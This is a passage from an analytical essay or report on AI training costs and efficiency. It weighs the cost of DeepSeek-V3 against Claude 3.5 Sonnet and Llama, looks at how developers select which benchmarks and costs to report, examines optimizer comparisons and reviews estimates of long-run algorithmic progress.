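The first premise is plausible but vague. If "a few" means two to five, Sonnet cost $20 million to $50 million, or 3.6 to 9 times as much as V3. An eightfold saving would correspond to about $45 million, so all but the top of that range supports his conclusion. The range also fits the little others have published. At $2 an hour, $20 million to $50 million buys 10 to 25 million GPU-hours, less than Meta used for its largest Llama, and Amodei calls Sonnet a mid-sized model. But he doesn't say how Anthropic priced its chips, and the twofold gap Cottier and colleagues found between pricing methods is enough to change whether his conclusion holds.

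The second premise is a guess, and Amodei presents it as one. He starts from a 2020 paper by his team, which suggested that better algorithms improved efficiency by a factor of 1.68 a year, and says the pace has probably increased significantly since. He also notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price. That means the price fell by a factor of about 6 a year, but prices include profit margins. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's large markup was probably the main reason o1 cost customers about 30 times as much as R1.

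Even at Amodei's rate, the dates he gives imply a saving somewhat smaller than his factor of 8. He writes that Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before his essay and that DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. He puts the age difference between the models at 7 to 10 months. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Doubling this to account for V3's weaker performance gives an expected saving of a factor of 4.5 to 6.3. V3 would then be exactly on trend if Sonnet had cost between $25 million and $35 million to train.

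The third premise has the least support. Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on the factor of 2, but he gives no calculation for it, though he calls it generous to V3. His reasons are that Sonnet remained well ahead in many internal and external tests and was much better at real-world coding. Outsiders can't see the internal tests. The next table uses the midpoint of his 7 to 10 months to show how fast costs would have had to fall each year to produce V3's saving.

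| Assumed cost of Sonnet | V3's saving | Yearly fall in cost if V3 is worse by a factor of 2 | Yearly fall in cost if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 times | 2.3 times | 6.1 times |
| $30 million | 5.4 times | 4.0 times | 11 times |
| $40 million | 7.2 times | 6.1 times | 16 times |
| $50 million | 9.0 times | 8.3 times | 22 times |

If Amodei is right about V3's performance, V3 could be behind his trend, on it or moderately ahead of it, depending on a figure he declined to give. If V3 was as good as Sonnet, it was ahead of his trend at every cost in the range. The yearly rates in the last column look dramatic partly because they are extrapolated from a single comparison spanning eight and a half months.

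Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so he had reasons to prefer the less impressive reading. He could have made his first premise much stronger by publishing the exact cost. He still called V3 "the real innovation" of DeepSeek's two releases, praised its handling of memory and its mixture of experts, and told ChinaTalk that the company was perhaps joining the small group able to train leading models.

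Epoch AI reached a similar view. Its best guess, judging by V3's base model, was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency. At Amodei's rate, efficiency doubles in six months, so those companies could have trained a model like V3 for about half what DeepSeek spent. This support is useful because Epoch AI does not sell a competing model, but Epoch AI also did not know how much compute the American companies had used.

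*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) offers another outside check. Its formulas predict about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, close to DeepSeek's figures, and it concludes that V3's design is not an exception to earlier scaling laws. But the formulas calculate compute from the size of a model and its training text. The paper acknowledges that they don't directly address performance, so they can't show whether V3 got more performance from each FLOP than its rivals did.

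### When are two models equally good?

A model that costs a fifth as much is a bargain only if it performs about as well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3's performance as "comparable" to that of leading closed models. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of research on language models, strengthens this to "matches or exceeds". DeepSeek's own results vary by task, and neither description holds for all of them.

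| Test | V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.5 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 64.8 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 51.6 | 20.3 | 23.6 |
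| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 |

How the three models rank depends on how much weight each test gets, as well as on which tests the developer reports. In the full set of 22 results, V3 scored higher than Sonnet on 16 and higher than GPT-4o on 20. Judged by the number of wins, V3 would be the best of the three, contrary to Amodei's claim that it was worse than Sonnet by a factor of 2. But a software company would probably care more about SWE-bench Verified, where Sonnet led by almost 9 points. V3's large leads are in mathematics and programming contests, the areas where DeepSeek had trained it on answers derived from R1.

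A difference in scores can correspond to a large difference in cost. To explain the scaling curve, Amodei imagined a model that solves 40 percent of important coding tasks for $10 million and 60 percent for $100 million. On that curve, gaining 20 points takes 10 times as much money. Sonnet's lead of 8.8 points on SWE-bench Verified would correspond to 2.8 times the cost, not far from his estimate. But V3's lead of 11.9 points on MATH-500 would correspond to 3.9 times the cost in the other direction. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would be about 2 times cheaper at equal performance on SWE-bench Verified and 21 times cheaper at equal performance on MATH-500. Amodei invented the curve as an illustration, and real curves differ from test to test, so these numbers show only how much the choice of test can change the result.

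Amodei's cost figure may also not cover the version of Sonnet that DeepSeek tested, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Amodei's dates put the training in early 2024, which fits the original version from June. If his figure covers only the original, it leaves out whatever Anthropic spent on improving the model for the October version.

The comparison with Llama is cleaner because DeepSeek could test both base models. On the Pile, Llama predicted the text about 1 percent better than V3, measured in bits per byte. Results for two smaller test models in DeepSeek's report give a rough idea of how much compute that gap represents. Between those models, 3.5 times as much compute lowered bits per byte by about 10 percent, from 0.729 to 0.658. At that rate, V3 would have needed about 15 percent more compute to match Llama, and its saving would shrink from 11.5 times to 10. Extra compute usually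 helps less as models improve. If it helped V3 only a third as much, the saving would be nearer 8.

On many other tests V3's base model beat Llama's, which would push the saving above 11.5, but the size of those leads depends on how DeepSeek ran the tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, DeepSeek measured 64.4 percent for V3 and 52.8 for Llama. Meta reports 61.6 for the same Llama model. DeepSeek scored the models by the probability they assigned to each possible answer, while Meta let Llama write out its reasoning first. V3 might also have scored higher that way, so comparing its 64.4 with Meta's 61.6 would be unfair to DeepSeek. But the two companies' scores for the same Llama model differ by 8.8 points. That is more than the 7.8 points by which the 405-billion-parameter model, trained with six times as much compute, beat the 70-billion one on MMLU-Pro in Meta's own tests.

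## What do developers choose to report, and do the gains survive independent tests?

DeepSeek chose which of V3's test scores to publish and which rivals' scores to list beside them. Every developer makes these choices, and also decides whether to announce a training cost and what to include in it.

DeepSeek published V3's GPU-hours with the model, and R1's eight months after that model's release. It has published none for V4, its main release of 2026. A company whose training run cost about what everyone expected has little to announce, so the public hears mostly about unusually cheap runs. Some of those runs are cheap partly through luck, for example because fewer chips failed. Suppose ten developers use equally good methods, but chance makes their costs vary with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the mean. On average, the cheapest run will cost about 31 percent less than the mean.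 If only that developer publishes its cost, its method will wrongly seem better than the others.

A developer that announces a cost can choose which stage of the work the figure covers. DeepSeek's table for V3 covered the final training run, and MiniMax later gave a dollar figure for reinforcement learning alone. Both companies labelled their figures correctly, but covering a narrower stage makes the figure smaller, and headlines tend to leave out which stage was counted.

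Developers can also write the tests themselves. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company collected about 200 programming tasks from its own engineers and kept 30 after checking their quality. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, solved 67 percent of them, against 47 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 70 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On another 30 tasks, typical of Chinese office work, DeepSeek reported a "non-loss rate", which counts both wins and ties, of 63 percent against Claude Opus 4.6. Such tests may be closer to what customers need than public benchmarks, but outsiders can't tell whether the models would have ranked the same on the about 170 programming tasks that DeepSeek dropped.

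Headlines can add another round of selection. According to the headline of Franzen's VentureBeat article (2026) on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model released that September, the model scored higher on benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The summary below it was more careful, saying that early third-party evidence pointed to good performance for the price "rather than a clean intelligence lead".

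### Who gains from a small number?

A developer with limited access to chips has several reasons to look frugal. Reporting a small training run on permitted chips helps it counter suspicion that it broke export rules, and suggests that the rules don't hold it back. It also gives customers a reason to believe that low prices can last. Patel and colleagues, however, suspected that DeepSeek was selling access to its models at cost to win market share.

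Well-funded developers have reasons to cite large budgets. A company seeking billions of dollars from investors has to explain why it needs the money, and a high cost of entry suggests that few competitors can follow. Fortune (2026) expected V4's low prices to raise questions about the competitive "moat" around OpenAI and Anthropic. Shares in MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, the company behind Z.ai, fell by more than 9 percent as V4 came out, so Chinese rivals also have money at stake in these comparisons.

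A developer's motives can suggest where to look for a distortion, but they are poor evidence that one exists. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had left the training compute out of the R1 paper because the number would show that it had more GPUs than it had publicly suggested. DeepSeek later disclosed that R1's added training cost $294,000 and used 512 chips, a quarter of the cluster that trained V3. Publishing that figure in January would have made DeepSeek look even more frugal. The suspected motive could still apply to the experiments behind R1, whose total compute DeepSeek has not disclosed.

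### Did DeepSeek leave out R1's weak results?

Patel and colleagues also called some of R1's benchmark comparisons misleading. They wrote that R1 "specifically doesn't mention benchmarks that they are not leading in", which made R1 hard to compare with OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek did report benchmarks on which R1 lost to o1. Epoch AI counted 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek quoted results for both models, and o1 was ahead on 6 of them. One was the factual test SimpleQA, where DeepSeek reported 47.0 percent for o1 and 30.1 percent for R1.

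A weaker version of the accusation could still be true, in which DeepSeek ran other tests, saw R1 do badly and left them out. A count of the published results can't rule this out. Epoch AI expected some such bias, because developers usually publish scores that make their own models look good. It therefore thought o1 was probably somewhat better overall, despite the nearly even score. Patel and colleagues supported their view with another analyst's chart and said that R1 was worse than o1 in many cases. That is evidence about R1's performance, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek had seen those results and withheld them.

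DeepSeek was not the only developer to report results selectively. Patel and colleagues note that Google published only three benchmarks for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the reasoning model it had released a month before R1.

DeepSeek's later behaviour also counts against the literal accusation. V4-Pro has the best score in only three of the 22 rows in DeepSeek's main comparison with five rivals, and DeepSeek says V4's reasoning trails the leading models by about three to six months. However, DeepSeek left some scores blank for two Chinese rivals because their services were too busy to answer, and it did not test GPT-5.4 on very long texts because many of its queries failed. These explanations are plausible, but an outsider would have to repeat the tests to know whether the missing scores matter.

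### Four later cost claims

In a June 2025 technical report, MiniMax gave the cost of the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model M1. In September, Alibaba said that training the base version of Qwen3-Next had used less than a tenth of the GPU-hours needed for its earlier model Qwen3-32B, and that the new model performed better. In November, CNBC reported that Moonshot AI's reasoning model Kimi K2 Thinking had cost $4.6 million to train, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

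DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, and several websites soon published a figure for its training cost. AI Newspaper Today's *DeepSeek V4* said that training had "reportedly" cost about $5.2 million. Foxxe Labs' *DeepSeek V4's $5.2M Training Cost Disrupts US AI Dominance* presented the same figure as an estimate.

| Claim | What it covers | Baseline | Source | Did the developer confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
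| MiniMax-M1: $534,700 | Reinforcement learning only, three weeks on 512 H800s | None for the dollar figure | MiniMax's technical report | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next: under 10 percent of the training cost | GPU-hours for pre-training | Alibaba's own Qwen3-32B | Alibaba's announcement | Yes, but only as a ratio |
| Kimi K2 Thinking: $4.6 million | Not stated | None | CNBC, from one unnamed person | No; Moonshot's chief executive said it was not an official number |
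| DeepSeek-V4: $5.2 million | Not stated | Budgets of $100 million or more for unnamed models | AI Newspaper Today and Foxxe Labs, neither with a source | No; DeepSeek has published no cost |

MiniMax's figure is internally consistent. Three weeks on 512 chips is about 258,000 GPU-hours, which implies a rental price of $2.07 an hour. It is less clear that the cost was low. M1's reinforcement learning cost 1.8 times as much as all of R1's added training, though DeepSeek had not yet disclosed R1's hours when MiniMax published. The figure also excludes an earlier step, in which MiniMax trained M1's base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, with 45.9 billion active parameters. By the rule of six, that took 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed of V3's chips and $2 per GPU-hour, it would have cost about $3.3 million, six times MiniMax's figure.

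Alibaba's claim has a named baseline, which makes it easier to analyse than a dollar figure. The baseline, Qwen3-32B, is a dense model that Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-Next uses about 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute, estimated with the rule of six, was about 4 percent of Qwen3-32B's, but Alibaba reported that it used 9.3 percent of the GPU-hours. Its chips therefore did less than half as much arithmetic per hour, which is a common problem with mixtures of experts.

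The choice of baseline matters even more here than it did for V3. Alibaba reports that Qwen3-Next needed a little under 80 percent of the GPU-hours used for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters. The saving is therefore about 1.25-fold against that model, compared with more than tenfold against another of Alibaba's earlier models. Qwen3-Next also performs better than the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the saving at equal performance would be larger, but Alibaba did not measure it.

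The $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is close to the estimated cost of pre-training Kimi K2, the model Moonshot built it from. K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little less than V3's pre-training. At V3's speed and price, that would cost $4.8 million. The unnamed person may have been describing K2's pre-training, in which case the figure leaves out the further training that made K2 a reasoning model. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, added that the true cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up much of it.

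### The missing cost of DeepSeek-V4

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the number of layers, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the amount of training text, but no GPU-hours and no cost. DeepSeek (2026) also published a model card for V4, which covers its design, licence and sources of data but has no compute figure either.

The published details are enough for a rough estimate. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

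6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times the compute used to pre-train V3. At V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour, it would take 7.9 million GPU-hours and cost $15.7 million. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $4.0 million on the same assumptions.

At $2 per GPU-hour, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost as little as $5.2 million only if each chip averaged 1,040 trillion FLOP per second. That is three times the speed of V3's chips and 52 percent of an SXM module's 8-bit peak. At the speed of V3's chips, DeepSeek would have had to pay 66 cents per GPU-hour. Neither is impossible, especially on newer chips, but nobody has offered evidence for either.

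The real hours were probably higher than the estimate. DeepSeek says it never had to rewind V3's run, but V4's training suffered sudden jumps in error, and DeepSeek had to return to earlier points in the run. It then developed a way of stabilising the choice of experts that added about 20 percent to the training time while it was on. DeepSeek used it only after a jump and says the extra time was negligible overall. V4's post-training was also more elaborate. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. If DeepSeek published a table like V3's for V4, it would have to state whether the hours included training the specialists.

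The $5.2 million probably started as speculation before the release. AI Newspaper Today describes a V4 with 37 billion active parameters, a memory system called Engram, and the ability to generate images and video. The V4 that DeepSeek released has 49 billion active parameters in its Pro version and handles only text. Engram is part of the architecture in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), which came out five months later. Foxxe Labs and Introl's *DeepSeek V4's 1-Trillion Parameter Architecture Targets Western AI Coding Dominance* both describe a model with 1 trillion parameters. The Introl article predicted a mid-February release and estimated the cost at about $10 million. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and its pre-training cost $5.3 million, so someone may have applied V3's figures to V4.

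DeepSeek's efficiency claims for V4 concern the computing resources needed to use the model. It says that with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as V3.2, an updated version of V3, and 10 percent as much memory for earlier text. Coverage such as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* emphasised low prices to customers. These figures can't replace the missing figure for V4's training cost.

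One comparison in *DeepSeek-V4* bears on training. The base version of V4-Flash scored higher than that of V3.2 on 17 of 24 tests, with 13 billion active parameters instead of 37 billion, which DeepSeek presents as evidence of efficiency. But V4-Flash trained on more than twice as much text as the original V3, so its training used only about 24 percent less compute than V3's. V3.2 also scored higher on some difficult tests, including MATH and the programming test BigCodeBench. DeepSeek credits the improvement to better design, data and training together, without measuring how much each contributed.

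### Retesting optimizers

Among training methods, researchers have tested optimizers especially carefully. An optimizer is the rule that turns each round of corrections into changes in a model's parameters. For years most developers used one called AdamW, while a series of papers reported that other optimizers were 1.4 to 2 times faster, and in one case 3 times faster.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these papers had compared a carefully adjusted new optimizer with a poorly adjusted old one. An optimizer has settings that researchers choose in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model. When Wen and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for AdamW, a small model trained about twice as fast. That matches the full speedup claimed for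 many new optimizers.

They then compared 11 optimizers, including AdamW, on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times the usual recommended amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter. On the smaller models, they varied one setting at a time and kept any change that clearly reduced the model's prediction error on unseen text, until no further change helped. This search would have taken too much compute on the largest model, so they predicted good settings from the smaller ones. They calculated each speed-up by estimating how much text AdamW would need to reach the same error. If AdamW needed 13 billion tokens to match another optimizer's result with 10 billion, the speed-up was 1.3.

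No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's parameters as a table instead of adjusting each number separately. They were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent across ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98, so the advantage no longer showed in the scores. Wen and colleagues predicted from these results that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

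Even the factor of 1.1 may overstate the saving in chip time. Wen and colleagues mainly counted tokens, because good software can keep the extra calculation these optimizers need below 10 percent per step. But an overhead close to 10 percent would cancel nearly all of a 1.1 speed-up.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They worked out mathematically how an optimizer's settings should change as a model gets wider and deeper. With settings chosen this way, Muon, Soap and the related method Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled the settings incorrectly, the advantage quickly disappeared.

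Comparisons of how much compute training methods save are fragile because a language model's prediction error falls very slowly as compute increases, roughly as compute to the power of −0.05. A 2 percent difference in error therefore corresponds to about a 40 percent difference in compute, so a slightly bad learning rate can create or hide a large apparent saving.

The two teams may disagree because of the settings used for the largest models. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predictions were good, but they describe this check only for AdamW. If the predicted settings for Muon were worse, its advantage would have shrunk for the reason Qiu and colleagues give. Both teams agree that small models show a real gain, well below a factor of two.

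Other test conditions can change which optimizer wins. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov and colleagues (2025) ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon. Wen and colleagues attributed this result mostly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. Semenov and colleagues' most thorough tests used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. V4-Pro's batches reached 94.4 million tokens, far above the range of either study.

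Large developers have nevertheless started to use Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of it, and DeepSeek used it for most of V4's parameters, citing faster and more stable training. These decisions are some evidence that Muon works, because a bad optimizer would have wasted millions of dollars of the companies' own money. But DeepSeek published no comparison with AdamW at V4's scale, so the size of the gain is unknown. Stability alone could also justify the change in a run with repeated jumps in error.

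### What DeepSeek tested inside V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes two main ablations that DeepSeek itself ran on some of V3's components. One tested multi-token prediction, which trains V3 to also predict the token after the next. The other tested DeepSeek's way of spreading tokens evenly among the experts, which keeps chips from standing idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but the penalty can interfere with learning. DeepSeek instead adjusts the choice of experts directly.

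DeepSeek ran both ablations on a model with 16 billion parameters and another with 229 billion. These are some of the larger model's results:

| Test | Without multi-token prediction | With it | Usual balancing | DeepSeek's balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.652 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.5 | 53.7 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
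| MATH (harder mathematics) | 38.6 | 39.8 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

Multi-token prediction hardly changed how well the model predicted ordinary text, so on that measure it saved almost no compute. It did help with programming. The model solved about 15 more of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the smaller model's score rose from 20.7 to 26.8 percent. This gain has some independent support. Researchers at Meta had reported in 2024 that a 13-billion-parameter model solved 12 percent more HumanEval problems when they trained it to predict several tokens at once.

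The new balancing method lowered the error on the Pile by 0.6 percent. Based on the difference in compute between DeepSeek's two test models, about 8 percent more compute would give the same improvement, so the compute-equivalent gain is 1.08. This gain is useful but tiny compared with the elevenfold gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

DeepSeek also compared 8-bit with 16-bit training on two models of about these sizes, and the prediction error differed by less than 0.25 percent. Even if the 8-bit models were worse by that full amount, they would need only about 3 to 5 percent more compute to catch up, while 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's peak speed. This is good evidence that 8-bit training did little harm at that scale.

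The V3 report has no such test for the largest savings. It does not compare V3's mixture of experts with a dense model trained on the same text, although fewer active parameters account for nearly all of V3's advantage over the largest Llama. DeepSeek had tested its compressed form of attention in the earlier V2 paper, where it clearly beat two common alternatives, but Epoch AI found it "unclear how much we can trust these results". DeepSeek also did not measure how much V3 gained from better training text.

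The ablations were also far smaller than V3's training run. In the test of multi-token prediction, the larger model trained on 540 billion tokens, under 4 percent of V3's total, and used about 2 percent of its compute. This gap is a concern because the optimizer studies show that a gain of 1.3 in small models can shrink to 1.1 in somewhat larger ones. They also show that two methods may need different settings for a fair comparison. DeepSeek kept everything else the same within each pair, which isolates the component but can favour whichever version the shared settings suit better. It also tested the components separately, so its results don't show whether the gains add up when one model uses them all.

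V4 kept V3's mixture of experts, multi-token prediction and balancing method, the last with a small added penalty. It dropped V3's rule that each token could go to experts on at most four servers, a limit that had reduced traffic between chips. DeepSeek writes that, to limit risk, it kept many components that already had some evidence behind them, and that this made V4's architecture "relatively complex". It plans to study which parts are essential.

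## What do announcements reveal about the pace of algorithmic progress?

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Five months later DeepSeek released V3, trained with about an eleventh of the compute. If those two releases were points on a trend, the compute needed for a given performance would be falling roughly 300-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. If that saving were repeated every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

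Neither rate is believable. Studies that use many models estimate a yearly gain of between about 1.6-fold and 20-fold. That range is still very wide, partly because gains in efficiency are hard to define.

### A gain that depends on scale

People usually express a compute-equivalent gain as a single number, such as 2 or 10. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function f, where an old training method with compute C performs exactly as well as a new one with compute C ÷ f(C). A single number is the value of f at one particular C.

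Suppose two methods need these amounts of compute, in arbitrary units, to reach three levels of performance:

| Performance | Old method (C) | New method | Gain f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Middle | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| High | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 |

A researcher who tests the new method only on small models will report a gain of 2. If a developer adopts the new method and trains one model a year, with 50 units of compute, then 1,000, then 20,000, its efficiency rises fivefold every year relative to the old method but stays the same relative to the new one, because the developer invented nothing after the first year.

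This happens whenever the new method's error falls faster as compute grows. If the old method's error is proportional to C^(−a) and the new method's to C^(−b), then f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b). With a equal to b, the gain is the same at every scale. With b larger than a, it keeps growing. ("Error" here means the part that more compute can remove, since no model can predict text perfectly.)

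### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

The best-known estimate of long-run progress is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the date, the number of parameters, the amount of training text, and the prediction error on standard test texts. They then fitted a formula in which the error falls as the model and its training text grow:

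error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective tokens)^β

The formula uses "effective" parameters and text to account for progress. It assumes that each year's better methods have the same effect as a fixed percentage more parameters and a fixed percentage more text. Ho and colleagues estimated those percentages from the data. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two percentages can be combined into a yearly gain in effective compute.

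The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months by this method, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Ho and colleagues extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000-fold. Later papers usually give the period as 2012 to 2023. The total is extremely sensitive to the rate because the gains compound. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 7,400-fold, while 14.3 months gives about 190-fold and 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold. The 22,000 figure comes from a slightly faster rate, pooled from ten versions of the formula.

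Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, and they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They also warned that recent methods might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models, and that their formula can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers choose how much text and compute to use partly according to how good their methods are. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, the formula attributes some of the gains from methods to the text and the estimate of progress is too low, whereas if good methods let developers use less text, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations,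 true progress of 45 percent a year appeared as 16.5 percent when the correlation between methods and text was 0.5, and as 93 percent when it was −0.5. DeepSeek combined strong methods with fewer chips than its American rivals, so it looks more like the case in which the estimate is too high.

Whitfill also roughly estimated the bias. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β, the exponent for training text, at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The yearly rate is the yearly fall in error divided by β, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too high. Growth compounds, so if the whole rate were nine times lower, nine years of progress would come to about threefold instead of 22,000-fold.

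Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Anson Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the sizes of the models in their data. But Ho later conceded in his article for Epoch AI that the objection was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### Looking for the gain in experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They measured each component's value by how much more compute the model needed without it. In a model with 3.6 million parameters, most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the simple formula a network applies to its intermediate numbers) reduced the compute needed by a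 factor of 1.17, and a newer way of marking each token's position reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Different schedules for the learning rate changed the result by less than 5 percent.

They also could not multiply the separate gains to get the combined gain. When they put back four old components at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the version with the old components, while multiplying the individual gains gave 3.55. They then compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, a type of network common in language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach the same error, while multiplying the individual gains gave 21.7.

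Gundlach and colleagues note that a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one modern component at a time from an AI model may exaggerate each component's value for the same reason, so adding up the improvements listed in a technical report like V3's may overstate their combined effect. The measurements also depend somewhat on the method. Gundlach and colleagues derived the 1.33 from lines fitted through models of many sizes, and using individual training runs instead gives 2.7.

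They took estimates from other papers for three changes they had not tested: factors of 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by 7.9, these give a total of 75.8. The estimate of 22,000 is 290 times as large.

Scale could account for most of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that the Transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.093 compared with 0.067 for the LSTM. In the formula above, that makes the gain proportional to C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the largest runs of 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the LSTM to an early Transformer.

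The second change that depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. They had followed OpenAI's Kaplan rule, named after its first author, which favoured larger models. In 2022 Google DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that they should use more text. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction produced a 3.7-fold gain at the 2023 scale. All other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold.

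The two changes that depend on scale account for 88 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply because going from 1 to 10 counts as much as going from 10 to 100. Developers could therefore get most of the measured progress by using two old discoveries on ever larger models, without a steady supply of new ones. Anyone who stayed with small models gained far less. Gundlach and colleagues think that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, progress in methods could amount to only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to better hardware over ten years.

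The measured rate of progress depends on the reference method just as much as in the invented example. If Transformers with mixtures of experts are trained with more compute each year, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year. Their efficiency relative to dense Transformers does not grow, because Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain. The chosen level of performance can also change the measured rate. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60 percent of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved every 0.67 months.

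### How far can small models be trusted?

The largest Transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters. V3 uses 37 billion for each token, nearly 1,300 times as many. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying the results to recent large models means extrapolating over five or more orders of magnitude of compute.

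Small errors in the exponents have a large effect on the total over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The central figure is also unsettled. The abstract of the revised paper gives 6,930 instead of 3,360, and Epoch AI quotes more than 20,000 from the first version, for a somewhat larger amount of compute.

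The fitted curves in the paper's appendix suggest a lower total. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, they imply a gain of about 365-fold for the entire step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, or 730-fold with a mixture of experts. Both curves already follow the best results at each level of compute, so the separate factor of 3.7 for rebalancing model size and training text may count the same gain twice.

The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. As with the optimizers, a poorly tuned baseline would exaggerate the gain.

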